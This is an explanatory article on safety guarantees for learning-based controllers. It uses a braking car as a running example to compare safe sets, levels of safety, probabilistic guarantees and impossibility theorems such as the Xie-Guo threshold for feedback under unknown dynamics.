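# Strong and weak safety guarantees for learning controllers, and the range of dynamics they cover

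## The control loop, the learning agent and the classes of dynamics

Control engineering deals with machines and processes that need steering while they run, such as an aircraft in turbulence, a chemical reactor or a car in traffic. A controller repeatedly measures the system and chooses an action, often many times a second. Traditionally, an engineer designs the controller beforehand from the physics. A learning controller improves its behaviour from data, often while it is already steering the machine. This helps when the physics is too complicated or too poorly known to write down, but a controller that learns while running has to act before it has learned enough to act well. Researchers therefore try to prove safety guarantees for such controllers, which are mathematical statements that the system will never enter forbidden conditions, or will do so only rarely. The strength of the guarantee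 they can prove depends on how much they can assume about the machine and the learner.

### The control loop and the stopping car

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the system in the field's usual notation:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

The index k counts time steps. The state x(k) lists the numbers that describe the system at step k, such as positions and speeds. The controller chooses the control input u(k). The disturbance w(k) is any outside influence, such as wind. The dynamics are the function f that turns these three into the next state. A controller, or policy, is a rule π that sets the input based on the state, u(k) = π(x(k)). A constraint is a condition on states and inputs that must always hold.

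The running example is a car heading for a wall. Its state has two entries, the speed v and the distance d to a line just short of the wall, and the constraint is d ≥ 0. Every tenth of a second the controller requests a deceleration u. The tyres deliver it up to a limit a, which the grip of the road sets, and a slope or a gust adds a disturbance w. Until the car stops, then,

v(k+1) = v(k) − 0.1 · (min(u(k), a) + w(k))

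and the distance shrinks by 0.1 times the average of the old and the new speed. On a dry road a is about 8 m/s². From 20 m/s, full braking lasts 20/8 = 2.5 seconds at an average speed of 10 m/s, so the car needs 25 m. The general formula is v²/(2a). The controller does not know a, and a great deal hangs on it: at 4 m/s² the same stop takes 50 m, and at 2 m/s² it takes 100 m.

### Why satisfying the constraint now is not safety

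If the car is 20 m from the line on the dry road and travelling at 20 m/s, it still satisfies the constraint, and under full braking it will do so for another 1.4 seconds. But it is certain to crash, because full braking will only slow it to about 9 m/s by the time it reaches the line, and no other input does better. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls such states inevitable collision states and gives a more extreme example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

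A useful definition of safety has to exclude them, and the standard way is to require invariance. A set S of states is control-invariant if, for every state x in S, some allowed input u keeps the next state f(x, u, w) in S for every disturbance w within its limits. A safe set is a control-invariant set whose states all satisfy the constraint. The definition covers only one step, but since that step ends in S, where another such input exists, the system can satisfy the constraint forever.

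For the car without disturbances, the largest safe set is all states with d ≥ v²/(2a). The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) derives the same set for a robot approaching a wall. Braking keeps the car in this set. Slowing from v to v′ takes (v² − v′²)/(2a) metres, so a car that started with at least v²/(2a) metres still has at least the v′²/(2a) it needs at its new speed. If a disturbance can reduce braking by up to 1 m/s², a falls from 8 to 7 m/s² in the worst case, and the required distance rises from 25 m to 28.6 m.

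A safe set need not be the largest one. The parked states, with v = 0 and d ≥ 0, form a safe set on their own, but a controller that stays in it never moves the car. Choosing the set is harder when the grip is unknown. If a designer draws the boundary for 8 m/s² and the road gives only 4 m/s², the car can come within 25 m of the line at full speed, and it then crosses the line at 14 m/s. Assuming 2 m/s² instead makes a car on dry tarmac start braking 75 m earlier than it needs to. This second kind of error is called conservatism, which means forbidding safe behaviour because the method cannot prove it safe.

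Control theory studies stability at least as much as safety. A stable system stays near a chosen resting point or returns to it, whereas safety concerns every point of the path. A controller that always brings the car to rest one metre from the line may be stable but unsafe if the car crosses the line on the way.

### What a learning agent does

A learning agent is a procedure that changes the controller as data come in. The standard example is reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its policy to maximise the expected total reward over time, usually with a discount on later rewards. Many versions of the method need no formula for f, because the agent tries inputs and records what follows. The danger also comes from trying inputs. An agent that has always braked 60 m before the wall has no data about braking at 40 m, and if the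 reward favours a quick arrival, it can find out whether the later stop works only by attempting it. A common way to explore is to pick a random action with some small probability. In a demonstration by Schoellig and colleagues, where a cart learns to swing up a hinged pole and balance it, performance during training was erratic and at times got worse, partly because of these random moves. This does no harm in a simulation. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, describe exploration as taking sub-optimal and possibly unsafe actions to learn the dynamics more accurately.

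Informative actions can be safe. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, describes a braking problem where the hardest braking is both safe and informative. Similarly, braking the stopping car hard while it is far from the wall reveals the grip and slows the car. Many systems have no such easy test. In those systems, the learner must gather its evidence before its first irreversible action, and the safety requirement limits what evidence it may gather.

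### How much the designer knows about the dynamics

The class of dynamics is the set of rules f that the true system might follow, given the designer's assumptions. Weaker assumptions give a broader class. Six classes recur in the literature, and the car can belong to any of them, depending on what its designer knows.

| Class of dynamics | What the designer assumes | The stopping car |
|---|---|---|
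| Known model | The formula for f, with its numbers | Grip and brakes measured in advance |
| Linear, unknown parameters | The next state is a weighted sum of state and input, with unknown weights | Each unit of pedal takes off a fixed but unknown amount of speed |
| Known model plus bounded error | A formula, and a limit on how wrong it can be | The deceleration limit a lies somewhere between 4 and 8 m/s² |
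| Unknown but smooth | No formula, only a limit on how quickly f changes | Grip varies along the road, by at most so much per metre |
| Contact or switching | Different rules in different situations, with abrupt changes between them | A sheet of ice begins at a sharp edge |
| Simulator or camera images only | The ability to run or watch the system | A driving simulator, or video through the windscreen |

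Aircraft come close to the first class, since their makers test them exhaustively. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A system that intervenes this late needs a good model of how the jet rolls and climbs. Hobbs and colleagues add that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs significantly from it, a caveat that matters for everything further down the table.

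Data-centre cooling is the best-documented case of a linear model with unknown parameters. Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, were motivated by Google's data centres. They assumed a linear system with random noise and a single action known to be safe at the outset. From a bound on the error in the estimated parameters, they computed how far the controller could move from that action without breaking the limits on the state. They tested this on a stylised model of the cooling. Later work used real server halls. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a controller for fan speeds and water flow that learned its linear model in a large commercial system by random exploration. Each control variable followed a random walk within a fixed range, and according to *Towards a Systematic Survey for Carbon Neutral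 Data Centers* (2021), a few hours of this were enough for effective and safe operation. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that the controller cut costs at Google by 17.9 per cent. Heat and airflow in a server hall are not really linear, but the approximation evidently worked well enough near the normal operating point.

A delivery drone with a parcel of unknown weight fits the third class. The designer has the equations for the bare drone, and the operator's maximum parcel weight limits how wrong they can be. Brunke and colleagues contrast two traditional ways to handle this uncertainty. Adaptive control treats the unknown as a parameter in a formula of known form and adjusts the controller as evidence arrives. Robust control seeks a single fixed controller that can handle every error within the bound. The class depends on what the designer knows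 as well as on the machine. If the designer knows how the parcel's mass enters the equations, the mass is an unknown parameter, and if not, its effect is a bounded error.

Off-road driving is harder, because nobody has a formula for how mud, gravel and wet grass affect a vehicle's motion. Schoellig and colleagues cite work that learns these terrain-dependent disturbances from data. To make predictions about ground the vehicle has not yet crossed, such a method needs an assumption of smoothness. A common one is a Lipschitz constant for f, which means that the outcomes of two situations differ by at most that constant times the difference between the situations. Each measurement then limits the values f can take nearby, but the assumption can be wrong. In a small demonstration, Schoellig and colleagues fitted models to a bumpy terrain profile with a gap in the measurements. Models with suitable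 built-in structure gave sensible predictions and error bars across the gap, whereas unsuitable structure could make the predictions both wrong and overconfident.

Walking robots violate even this assumption. One set of equations applies while a foot is in the air and another when it touches the ground, so a millimetre of height can determine whether the ground exerts a force on the foot. Four-legged robots that learned to walk by reinforcement learning are the standard example. Drone racing is probably the best-known case of the last class, with a policy trained largely in simulation reaching the level of human champions in 2023. A simulator lets the designer generate as many sample runs as the computer allows, but it need not supply a formula to analyse, and the real drone will differ from the simulated one. Cameras add a separate difficulty, because the safe set is a set of states and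 a controller that receives only pixels may not be able to determine the current state.

Each step down the table generally leaves less to base a proof on, but the order of the six classes is rough. A legged robot with a perfectly known contact model is in one sense a known system, and some simulators are just a known formula in code.

### How free the learner is

The second kind of breadth concerns the learning agent. At the narrow end, an engineer fixes the structure of the controller and lets the agent tune a few numbers, called gains. Schoellig and colleagues tuned one gain of a pole-balancing controller this way. Each trial used 30 seconds of data, and the search came close to the best value after five iterations. Much of what the engineer knows about the fixed structure still applies to the tuned controller.

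A neural network whose weights no longer change after training is a broader case. It may have thousands or millions of weights, and few people could predict its behavior by looking at them, but it is still a fixed function that can be analyzed. For networks made of the usual building blocks, the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices (here, the norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector) is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how sharply the output can change when the input changes slightly. Engineers have used such networks to imitate slower planning controllers, and some of these networks have run on production-grade control units for cars.

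At the broad end, the designer assumes nothing about the agent. *LUCID* (2025), a method for certifying systems with unknown dynamics, defines a black-box policy as a neural network or any other function that produces an action from the current state. This definition is very general, but it still describes a fixed function. An agent that keeps learning while in control may later respond differently to the same state, so a guarantee for its current policy does not cover later ones. The most permissive guarantees therefore hold for any sequence of actions from any source. The F-16's collision-avoidance system is of this kind, since the controller it overruled was an unconscious human pilot.

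That case also shows that the two kinds of breadth need not weaken a guarantee equally. Hobbs and colleagues describe safety mechanisms whose guarantee holds for all time regardless of the controller they supervise, provided that the model is right. When the dynamics are known, then, allowing any learner may weaken the guarantee only slightly. Unknown dynamics are harder to deal with. Brunke and colleagues state that a safety guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure in the way the problem is set up. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) notes that, when the designer knows almost nothing about the system, methods that aim at safety over a whole run typically need some prior constant, such as a Lipschitz constant, to get from finitely many samples to all the states in between. Without one, such strong guarantees are generally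 out of reach.

The methods in the survey table of Schoellig and colleagues differ widely in their assumptions and guarantees. Methods that fit a linear model assume linear structure, at least locally, and can guarantee that constraints hold for every error within a bound. Model-free reinforcement learning needs little more than a reward and a list of states and actions, and the table lists its guarantees as "none intrinsic". Guarantees between these extremes range from no violation ever, to no violation with a stated probability, to a limit on the average amount of violation. The question is how the guarantee must weaken as the class of dynamics gets broader or the learner gets more freedom.

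## What makes one safety guarantee stronger than another

### Three levels of safety

Brunke and colleagues write each constraint as a function c of the state, the input and the disturbance, which is zero or negative when the constraint holds. For the stopping car c is −d, so it turns positive when the car crosses the line. They then define three levels of safety. At Level III, the strongest, the constraint is hard:

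c(x(k), u(k), w(k)) ≤ 0 for every step k from 0 to N

where N is the last step of the run. At Level II it holds with at least a stated probability p:

Pr[c(x(k), u(k), w(k)) ≤ 0] ≥ p for every step k from 0 to N

Setting p to 1 gives Level III, apart from events of probability zero. At Level I the controller is only encouraged to respect the constraint, and there are two common ways to do this. One replaces the zero on the right-hand side with a slack ε ≥ 0 and adds a penalty to the controller's objective whenever ε is above zero. Nothing limits ε, so the car may cross the line if arriving sooner is worth more than the penalty. The other way limits the expected total over a run to a budget D:

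E[c(x(0), u(0), w(0)) + … + c(x(N−1), u(N−1), w(N−1))] ≤ D

Designers use a cost c that is zero in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. If c were −d, a long approach far from the wall would build up a large negative total that would offset a crash at the end.

Real systems often mix the levels. Limits on the input are usually hard (a brake pedal, for example, cannot go past its stop), while limits on the state may be soft. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems, a soft constraint with a large enough linear penalty gives exactly the hard-constrained solution whenever one exists. If none exists, as when a car is already too close to stop, the hard-constrained problem has no answer, but the soft-constrained one still gives the least bad option, which is to brake.

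### Per step or per run

The Level II formula applies to each step separately, but passengers need the whole run to be safe. At ten steps a second, a 100-second run has 1,000 steps. If each step is safe with probability 99.9 per cent and failures are independent, the chance that the whole run is safe is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

The share of runs without a failure depends heavily on whether failures at different steps are independent. Suppose a controller is safe at 99.9 per cent of steps and each run lasts 1,000 steps. Then 99.9 per cent of runs are free of failures if the failures fill every step of a few runs, but none are if every run has exactly one failure. The per-step rate is compatible with any share in between. For a car on a road whose grip is unknown but constant, failures would tend to cluster in the same runs, because a slippery road is slippery at every step.

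The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, converts a per-step safety guarantee into one for a whole run without assuming that failures are independent. The probability of at least one failure during a run is at most the sum of the failure probabilities at each step. Keeping the failure probability at each step below 0.01/1,000, or 10⁻⁵, is therefore enough to make 99 per cent of 1,000-step runs free of failures. This limit is almost exactly what is required if failures are independent, but stricter than necessary if they are clustered.

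Even if a controller has only a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing at each step, and failures are independent, its chance of completing a full day of driving (864,000 steps) without a failure is about 0.02 per cent. A probability of safety for a whole run therefore means little unless the length of the run is stated. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) makes the length explicit by tightening the constraints just enough to preserve the required probability of safety up to a chosen time.

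The union bound also means that the three levels do not always run from weakest to strongest. Suppose the cost is 1 for each step the car spends beyond the line and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost is then the sum of the per-step failure probabilities, so it is at least as large as the probability of any failure during the run. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this to show that limiting the expected cost also limits the probability that a run fails. If the limit is 0.01, at least 99 per cent of runs have no failures. This limit has the form of a Level I guarantee, but it is much stronger than a Level II guarantee with p = 0.999, which allows 63 per cent of runs to fail when failures are independent.

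The reverse does not hold. If one run in 100 crosses the safety limit and stays there for 200 steps, 99 per cent of runs are clean but the average is two violations per run, 200 times the budget. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the two kinds of constraint are not equivalent, and also analyses the effect of discounting later costs, as is usual in reinforcement learning. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a crash at step 1,000 counts for about 1/23,000 of a crash at the first step. With that factor and a 1 per cent failure target, the paper's formula for 1,000 steps gives an uninformative bound on the failure probability, well above 1.

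### Disturbances, starting states and training

The strength of a guarantee also depends on its model of disturbances. Schoellig and colleagues distinguish robust formulations, which allow any disturbance in a bounded set, from stochastic ones, which assign disturbances a probability distribution. Suppose that gusts change the car's deceleration by up to 1 m/s² in either direction. For a stop from 20 m/s, a worst-case guarantee needs an extra 3.6 m, as before. If the gusts' effects are instead independent from step to step and uniformly distributed over that range, they mostly cancel out. The stopping distance then has a standard deviation of about 0.4 m, and an extra 1.3 m covers 99.9 per cent of stops.

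The smaller margin, 1.3 m, depends on the disturbances being independent from step to step. It is too small on a long downhill slope, which pushes the car the same way at every step. On the other hand, no worst-case guarantee for a moving car could cover every gust that a normal distribution allows, because the gusts can be any size.

A constraint can be hard or soft regardless of whether the disturbance is worst-case or random. *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) combines a soft constraint with a worst-case disturbance. It divides the states of an aircraft that has lost propulsion into nominal, degraded and critical. The aircraft must never enter a critical state. It may spend time in degraded states, for example under higher structural loads than usual, but the accumulated penalty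 must stay within a fixed limit for any wind within the assumed bounds. Banning degraded states could make the landing less safe, because the pilot may have to accept those loads to reach the runway.

Their analysis also proves that raising the cost of degraded operation can never enlarge the set of states from which a safe landing is certain. Making a constraint stricter can therefore leave a designer with a guarantee that covers fewer starting states. As the cost grows without limit, suitable families of cost functions recover the hard constraint.

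Every guarantee has such a set of starting states, even if it is not stated. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) defines a system as safe if it never enters the unsafe set when it starts within a given set of initial conditions. Many formulations in reinforcement learning instead average over a distribution of starting states, which can hide states from which the system always fails. For example, if one run in 200 starts at 20 m/s and only 20 m from the line, all of those runs crash, but 99.5 per cent of runs overall can still be safe.

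Guarantees also differ in when they begin. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods for constraints that must hold at every step, describes learning as a sequence of policies. Safety after convergence requires only the final policy to satisfy the constraint, while safety during training requires every policy in the sequence to do so. If a car learns on a real road and 1 per cent of its 10,000 training runs end in a crash, it crashes 100 times before the controller is finished, even if the final policy is safe.

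Wachi and colleagues mark in a table which algorithms have each kind of guarantee. Of the ten they list for limits that must hold at every step with probability one, nine guarantee safety both during and after training. Among the algorithms that learn by acting under a limit on expected total cost, most have no safety guarantee in the table, or one that begins only after convergence. Algorithms that learn only from recorded data are safe during training because they take no actions while learning.

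### Why guarantees are only partly ordered

One guarantee is at least as strong as another if, on every system, every controller that meets the first also meets the second. Wachi and colleagues apply a similar test to seven common formulations by comparing the sets of policies each constraint allows. Some of the formulations are closer than they look. For example, a limit on the total cost of a run becomes a limit on each step if the controller tracks how much of the total remains. A car that may spend ten seconds per trip above the speed limit can check at every step how much of that time it has left.

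Many pairs of guarantees cannot be ranked at all. Take these two for the stopping car:

- It never crashes if the road allows a deceleration of at least 4 m/s².
- It completes 99 per cent of runs on this town's roads without a crash.

The braking guarantee holds in any town and at any hour, even on the worst road that meets its condition. It does not apply on ice, where the deceleration may be only 1 m/s² and a stop from 20 m/s takes 200 m. The town guarantee applies only to the town it was made for. It includes icy mornings in proportion to how often they occur, but it allows one crash in 100 runs, and those crashes could all happen at the same steep junction.

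To compare the two guarantees in this town, one would need to know what share of runs meet a road below 4 m/s², a figure that neither guarantee includes. If the share is 2 per cent, the braking guarantee covers only 98 per cent of runs, fewer than the town guarantee does. If it is 0.1 per cent, the braking guarantee covers 99.9 per cent.

A hard constraint allows no exceptions within its assumptions, but whether it is well founded depends on the evidence for those assumptions. An engineer who measured the town's roads in August may have a hard guarantee for January but has little reason to rely on it. Brunke and colleagues list the need to justify such assumptions among the field's open problems. Many guarantees assume a known Lipschitz constant or a known bound on the disturbance, and both are difficult to verify before the robot operates.

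Reviewers can disagree about which kind of guarantee a method has. RL-CBF, published in 2019, corrects a learning agent's actions using a partly known model and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function with error bars. In their surveys, Wachi and colleagues list RL-CBF as safe during training, but Zhao and colleagues list it as safe after convergence. Zhao and colleagues also note that its guarantee depends heavily on the known part of the model having the right form and on the error bars being accurate.

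### The trade-off as the field states it

Both the 2023 survey and the October 2026 tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues set assumptions beside guarantees in a table. These rows are typical:

| Source | Method | What it requires | Safety guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Reachability-based trajectory safeguard: the agent chooses only among plans already checked | Explicit equations for the dynamics | At every step, during training |
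| Zhao and colleagues | Implicit safe set algorithm: a simulator tests each action first | A simulator that matches the system (a "digital twin") | At every step, during training |
| Zhao and colleagues | Uncertainty-aware version of the same algorithm, with a learned model | Lipschitz dynamics and data from across the state space | During training, but probabilistic |
| Zhao and colleagues | Recovery RL: a learned estimate of danger triggers a backup policy | No assumption listed | None |
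| Schoellig and colleagues | Linear regression | Linear structure, at least locally, or known basis functions | Constraints hold for all errors within a bound, or with a stated probability |
| Schoellig and colleagues | Gaussian process | A prior mean, a kernel (which encodes how smooth the function is) and a noise model | Constraints hold with a stated probability, or in the worst case within the error bars |
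| Schoellig and colleagues | Model-free reinforcement learning | A reward and a definition of states and actions | "None intrinsic" |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that every theoretical guarantee requires either prior knowledge or assumptions about the dynamics. Weaker assumptions give weaker guarantees but let a method scale to more systems. They cite snake robots and humanoids as machines whose dynamics are too complicated for the theory. The methods that apply to the widest range of systems do not guarantee safety at individual steps.

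The strength of a safety guarantee depends largely on whether the designer has reliable information about situations the system has not yet been in. Equations for the system's dynamics can provide this information, and so can a perfect simulator. The implicit safe set algorithm uses a simulator instead of equations, and its guarantee is as strong as that of a method that needs them. The simulator can predict the next state for any action in any state, so it contains the same information as the equations.

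Data can replace some of that information, but it can take a great many measurements. The uncertainty-aware version needs measurements on a grid covering the state space. With ten grid points per variable, the car's two variables require 100 measurements, while a drone with twelve variables would require a trillion. The method needs this data in addition to the modest-looking assumption of Lipschitz dynamics listed in the table.

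The word "intrinsic" in the last row also matters, because a safety guarantee can come from something added to the learning algorithm. In one demonstration, Schoellig and colleagues added a safety filter to a model-free agent balancing a pole on a cart. The cart stayed within its permitted stretch of track, and the agent reached high scores after fewer trials than without the filter. The learning algorithm still assumed nothing about the dynamics, but the filter that supplied the guarantee needed a model of them.

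### Is the pattern a law or a habit?

A safety guarantee can be stronger because it covers a broader class of dynamics. A controller that is safe for all dynamics in a broad class is also safe for those in any narrower class inside it, so broadening the class can rule out controllers but never add any. In the car example, halving the lowest deceleration the road might allow doubles the distance the car needs to stop, and with no lower limit, the car is certain to be safe only if it stays parked.

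The guarantee stays at Level III throughout this example, but the set of states it covers shrinks until it has no practical use. A designer who assumes less about the dynamics can therefore keep the same level of guarantee by accepting more conservatism. The trade-off is between the breadth of the class of dynamics, the strength of the guarantee and how much the system may still do. For some classes, theorems show that no controller can avoid this trade-off.

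Logic does not determine how much the range of dynamics must narrow to get a stronger guarantee, however, and the tables are weaker evidence on this question. They record what researchers have managed to prove for particular methods, and Schoellig and colleagues describe their entries as representative examples. A missing guarantee may mean that nobody has found the proof yet. According to Kushwaha and Biron, work on safe reinforcement learning with certificates has shifted decisively from model-based to model-free methods since 2017. But they say it is still an open question whether a certificate remains valid when a neural network only approximates it, and how to extend these methods to systems with many state variables.

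The best test case so far is the work of Mestres and colleagues, from November 2026. Their method is model-free and the dynamics are unknown, yet they prove that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy during training stays within a small margin of the safety limit. The margin depends on how biased the estimates are and on how many runs the agent makes between updates. The entry "none intrinsic" therefore does not hold for everything called model-free learning.

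The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it limits each policy's probability of failure without ruling out individual crashes. Suppose the limit is one crash per 100 runs, and the designer wants 99 per cent confidence over 1,000 updates with a sampling error of one percentage point. The formula behind the guarantee then requires at least 250,000 runs per update, during which a policy exactly at the limit would crash about 2,500 times. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but on a road it would be unacceptable.

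The method avoids assumptions about the dynamics by making others about the sampling. Its proof also requires that the safety measure change smoothly as the policy changes and that the bias of the estimates have a known bound. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments with a humanoid robot and a drone did not meet some of the conditions, including the required number of runs, and that they have no tight bounds on the bias. In those experiments, they also limited accumulated cost instead of failure probability, because limiting failure probability tended to stall learning.

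## Limits that no controller can pass when the dynamics are unknown

For some classes of dynamics, every controller fails on at least one member. Control theorists have found the point where this begins for several simple systems. Most of their theorems concern a very weak form of stability, which requires only that the state stay within some finite range, however large. If no controller can achieve even that, none can keep the state within fixed bounds, so these impossibility theorems also apply to safety.

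### The Xie–Guo threshold

Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, studied a system with a single state variable:

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1)

The controller measures x exactly, and its input u adds directly to the next state. The disturbance w is bounded, but the controller does not know the bound. It does not know f either. The only assumption about f is that some constants L and c satisfy

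|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| + c for all x and y.

With c = 0 this is the ordinary Lipschitz condition. The constant c can be any finite size and lets f jump. The generalised Lipschitz constant of f is the infimum of the values of L for which the condition holds with some finite c. It is the factor by which the gap between two distant states can grow in one step if the controller does nothing.

The theorem gives an exact threshold of 3/2 + √2, or about 2.914. If L is below it, a single controller keeps the state and the input bounded for every such f, every starting state and every bounded disturbance. If L is at or above it, then for every controller, some f in the class drives the state to infinity. This covers any rule that uses past and present measurements, even with unlimited memory and computing time.

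A simple controller works below the threshold. After each step, it subtracts the input it applied from the new state, which leaves f(x(t)) + w(t+1), and stores this response with x(t). It then sets the next input to the midpoint of the range of states visited so far, minus the response stored with the state nearest to the present one. If f had the same value at both states and there were no disturbances, the next state would be the midpoint. In general, the next state differs from the midpoint by at most L times the distance between the present state and the nearest stored one, plus a constant.

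With no disturbance, a start at 0 and no input at the first step, f(x) = 2x + 1 gives the states 0, 1, 2.5, 4.25, 5.625 and 5.5625, so the range stops growing at the fifth step. Every point in the range is then within 0.875 of a stored state, so the next state lands within 1.75 of the midpoint, and the system stays between 0 and 5.625 from then on. With f(x) = 3x + 1, the states are 0, 1, 3.5, 9.25, 21.875 and 48.8, and they keep growing, eventually doubling at every step.

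Yao (2026), in *Universal Stabilization with Six Records*, gives the recurrence behind both sequences:

x(t+1) = (L + ½)·x(t) − L·x(t−1)

Its solutions depend on the roots of z² − (L + ½)z + L = 0. If the roots are complex, the solution oscillates, so a growing sequence eventually starts to decrease. For L above 1, the roots are real when L is at least 3/2 + √2, and a growing sequence then keeps growing forever.

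That calculation shows only that one controller fails. An engineer who knew that f was a straight line could compute it from two responses and easily control 3x + 1. To prove that every controller fails, Xie and Guo construct f step by step, as an adversary would. Suppose the state has just moved a distance δ beyond the range it had visited before. The responses so far still allow f at this new point to take any value within L·δ of its value at the nearest visited state. The controller must choose u before it learns this value. Whatever it chooses, the adversary can pick one end of the interval and put the next state at least L·δ from the midpoint of the range. The range therefore grows at least as fast as in the recurrence. At the end, the adversary joins the chosen points with straight lines, which gives one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. If that function had been the true dynamics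 from the start, the controller would have measured the same states.

Knowing more about f raises the threshold. Xie and Guo consider functions with a symmetry, for instance f(−x) = f(x), where each response also reveals f at the mirror-image state. The controller can then aim at zero, and only r(t), the largest distance from zero so far, matters. In the worst case r(t+1) = L·(r(t) − r(t−1)), which can grow forever only if L² ≥ 4L, so the threshold is 4.

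More memory does not help a controller above the threshold, because the information it lacks is about f at states the system has not yet reached. The original controller stores every response, but Yao proved in November 2026 that six are enough for any L below the threshold. Yao's controller computes a distance R, which is at least a sixth of the visited range and at least the largest amount by which the range has ever grown in one step. It deletes a record whenever the two records on either side of it are within 2R of each other. Seven surviving records would span more than 6R, which is more than the whole range, so at most six survive, and the present state is always within R of one of them. In a simulated voltage converter, Yao's controller kept between two and six records, while an older scheme kept up to 190. The largest voltage error with Yao's controller was comparable to those of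 two standard controllers.

Below the threshold the state stays bounded, but the bound can be far too large to be safe. For f(x) = 2.9x + 1 under the nearest-neighbour controller, a state that starts at 0 climbs for 52 steps and reaches about 9 × 10¹¹ before it turns round. No controller can guarantee a limit that the designer sets in advance, even when L is zero, because f(x(0)) can be any number and so no first input keeps x(1) within the limit for every f in the class.

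### More state variables and faster growth

Most machines have more than one state variable. Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, takes the same equation with states, inputs and disturbances that are lists of d numbers. An exact threshold exists for every d, and as d grows it approaches

1 + (log d)/(2d) + terms of order (log log d)/d.

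The threshold is a growth factor per sampling step, so it also determines how long the gap between two uncontrolled states takes to double.

| State variables | Threshold for L | Time for a gap to double at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.914 | Less than one step |
| 2 | At least 1.4 | About two steps at most |
| 100 | Above 1, below 1.141 | More than 5 steps |
| 1,000 | Above 1, below 1.01975 | More than 35 steps |

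If L is below 1, the state stays bounded without control, so feedback contributes only the amount by which the threshold exceeds 1. That amount falls from 1.9 with one variable to less than 0.02 with a thousand. For 100 variables, the leading term alone gives a threshold of 1.023, but the smaller terms still matter at that size, and the true value could be anywhere in the interval in the table.

Geometry suggests why more variables make control harder. On a line, a few visited states divide the range into short intervals, so every later state within that range is close to one already visited. In 100 dimensions, 101 states can all be equally far from one another, so a system can visit a great many states and the next one can still be far from all of them.

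The proof also has to change, because in higher dimensions there is no interval whose length can be tracked. Liu treats the problem as a game in which the controller chooses inputs and an adversary chooses responses. The adversary wins if the state is unbounded and the responses satisfy the generalised Lipschitz condition for some finite c. Borel determinacy, a general theorem about infinite games, implies that for each L one of the two players has a winning strategy. When the adversary has one, an extension theorem turns its responses into a single function on the whole space. At the threshold itself, there is already such a function for every controller, and it makes the state unbounded without any disturbance.

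Dependence on the past has a similar effect. *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, Guo's survey of this line of work, includes a theorem on systems whose next state depends on several earlier ones. With two earlier states, the theorem's formula rules out every controller once L reaches about 1.8.

All these results limit f to growth roughly in proportion to the state, and some forces grow faster. Air resistance, for example, grows roughly with the square of speed. Suppose the controller knows the form of the dynamics and lacks only one number, θ:

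y(t+1) = θ·y(t)^b + u(t) + w(t+1)

Guo gives the exact limit for random disturbances. Some controller works if b is below 4, and none works if b is 4 or more. A rough calculation shows why the limit is 4. A disturbance of size 1 at state y leaves an error of about 1/y^b in the estimate of θ. At the next state y′, the error in the predicted motion is then about (y′/y)^b. With b = 3, a state that has gone from 10 to 100 can next reach 1,000 and then 1,000 again, but after that the error is only about 1, so the growth stops. With b = 4, the same start can lead to 10⁴, 10⁸ and 10¹⁶, with the state squaring at each step. Without disturbances, one observation would reveal θ exactly, so a controller could work for any b.

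Liu (2026) proves in *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* that, for bounded disturbances, the limit falls from 4 to 3√3/2, or about 2.598, when the exponent b is also unknown. This holds if b can lie anywhere in an interval, however short, around its nominal value. Estimating two unknown numbers requires two observations, and the older one, made at a smaller state, limits the accuracy. The error is roughly (y(t)/y(t−2))^b. With b near 3, the states 1, 10 and 100 can now lead to 10⁶ and then 10¹⁵.

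If b belongs to a known finite set, the limit is 4 again. A controller exists when the only candidates are 2.70 and 2.71, but not when b may be any number between them. Both sets span 0.01, so a class's span is a poor measure of how hard it is to control. With two candidates, observations at large states can rule one out, leaving only the coefficient to learn. With an interval, some uncertainty about the exponent always remains, and its effect grows with the state. Guo adds that if a polynomial has enough unknown coefficients, no controller works in general for any degree above 1.

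### Why a safe learner needs prior knowledge

In every system so far, the controller knows exactly what its input does, since one unit of u moves the next state by one unit. Without that knowledge, the very first action can be the problem. Consider

x′ = 1.5x + bu

where x = 1 is the present state, x′ is the next one, and the constraint is |x′| ≤ 1. The learner knows everything except whether b is +1 or −1. If b is +1, the safe inputs are those from −2.5 to −0.5. If b is −1, they are those from 0.5 to 2.5. The two ranges do not overlap, and doing nothing gives 1.5, which violates the constraint in both cases. A controller that tosses a coin between u = −1 and u = +1 is safe with probability one half, and no other rule guarantees more for both signs.

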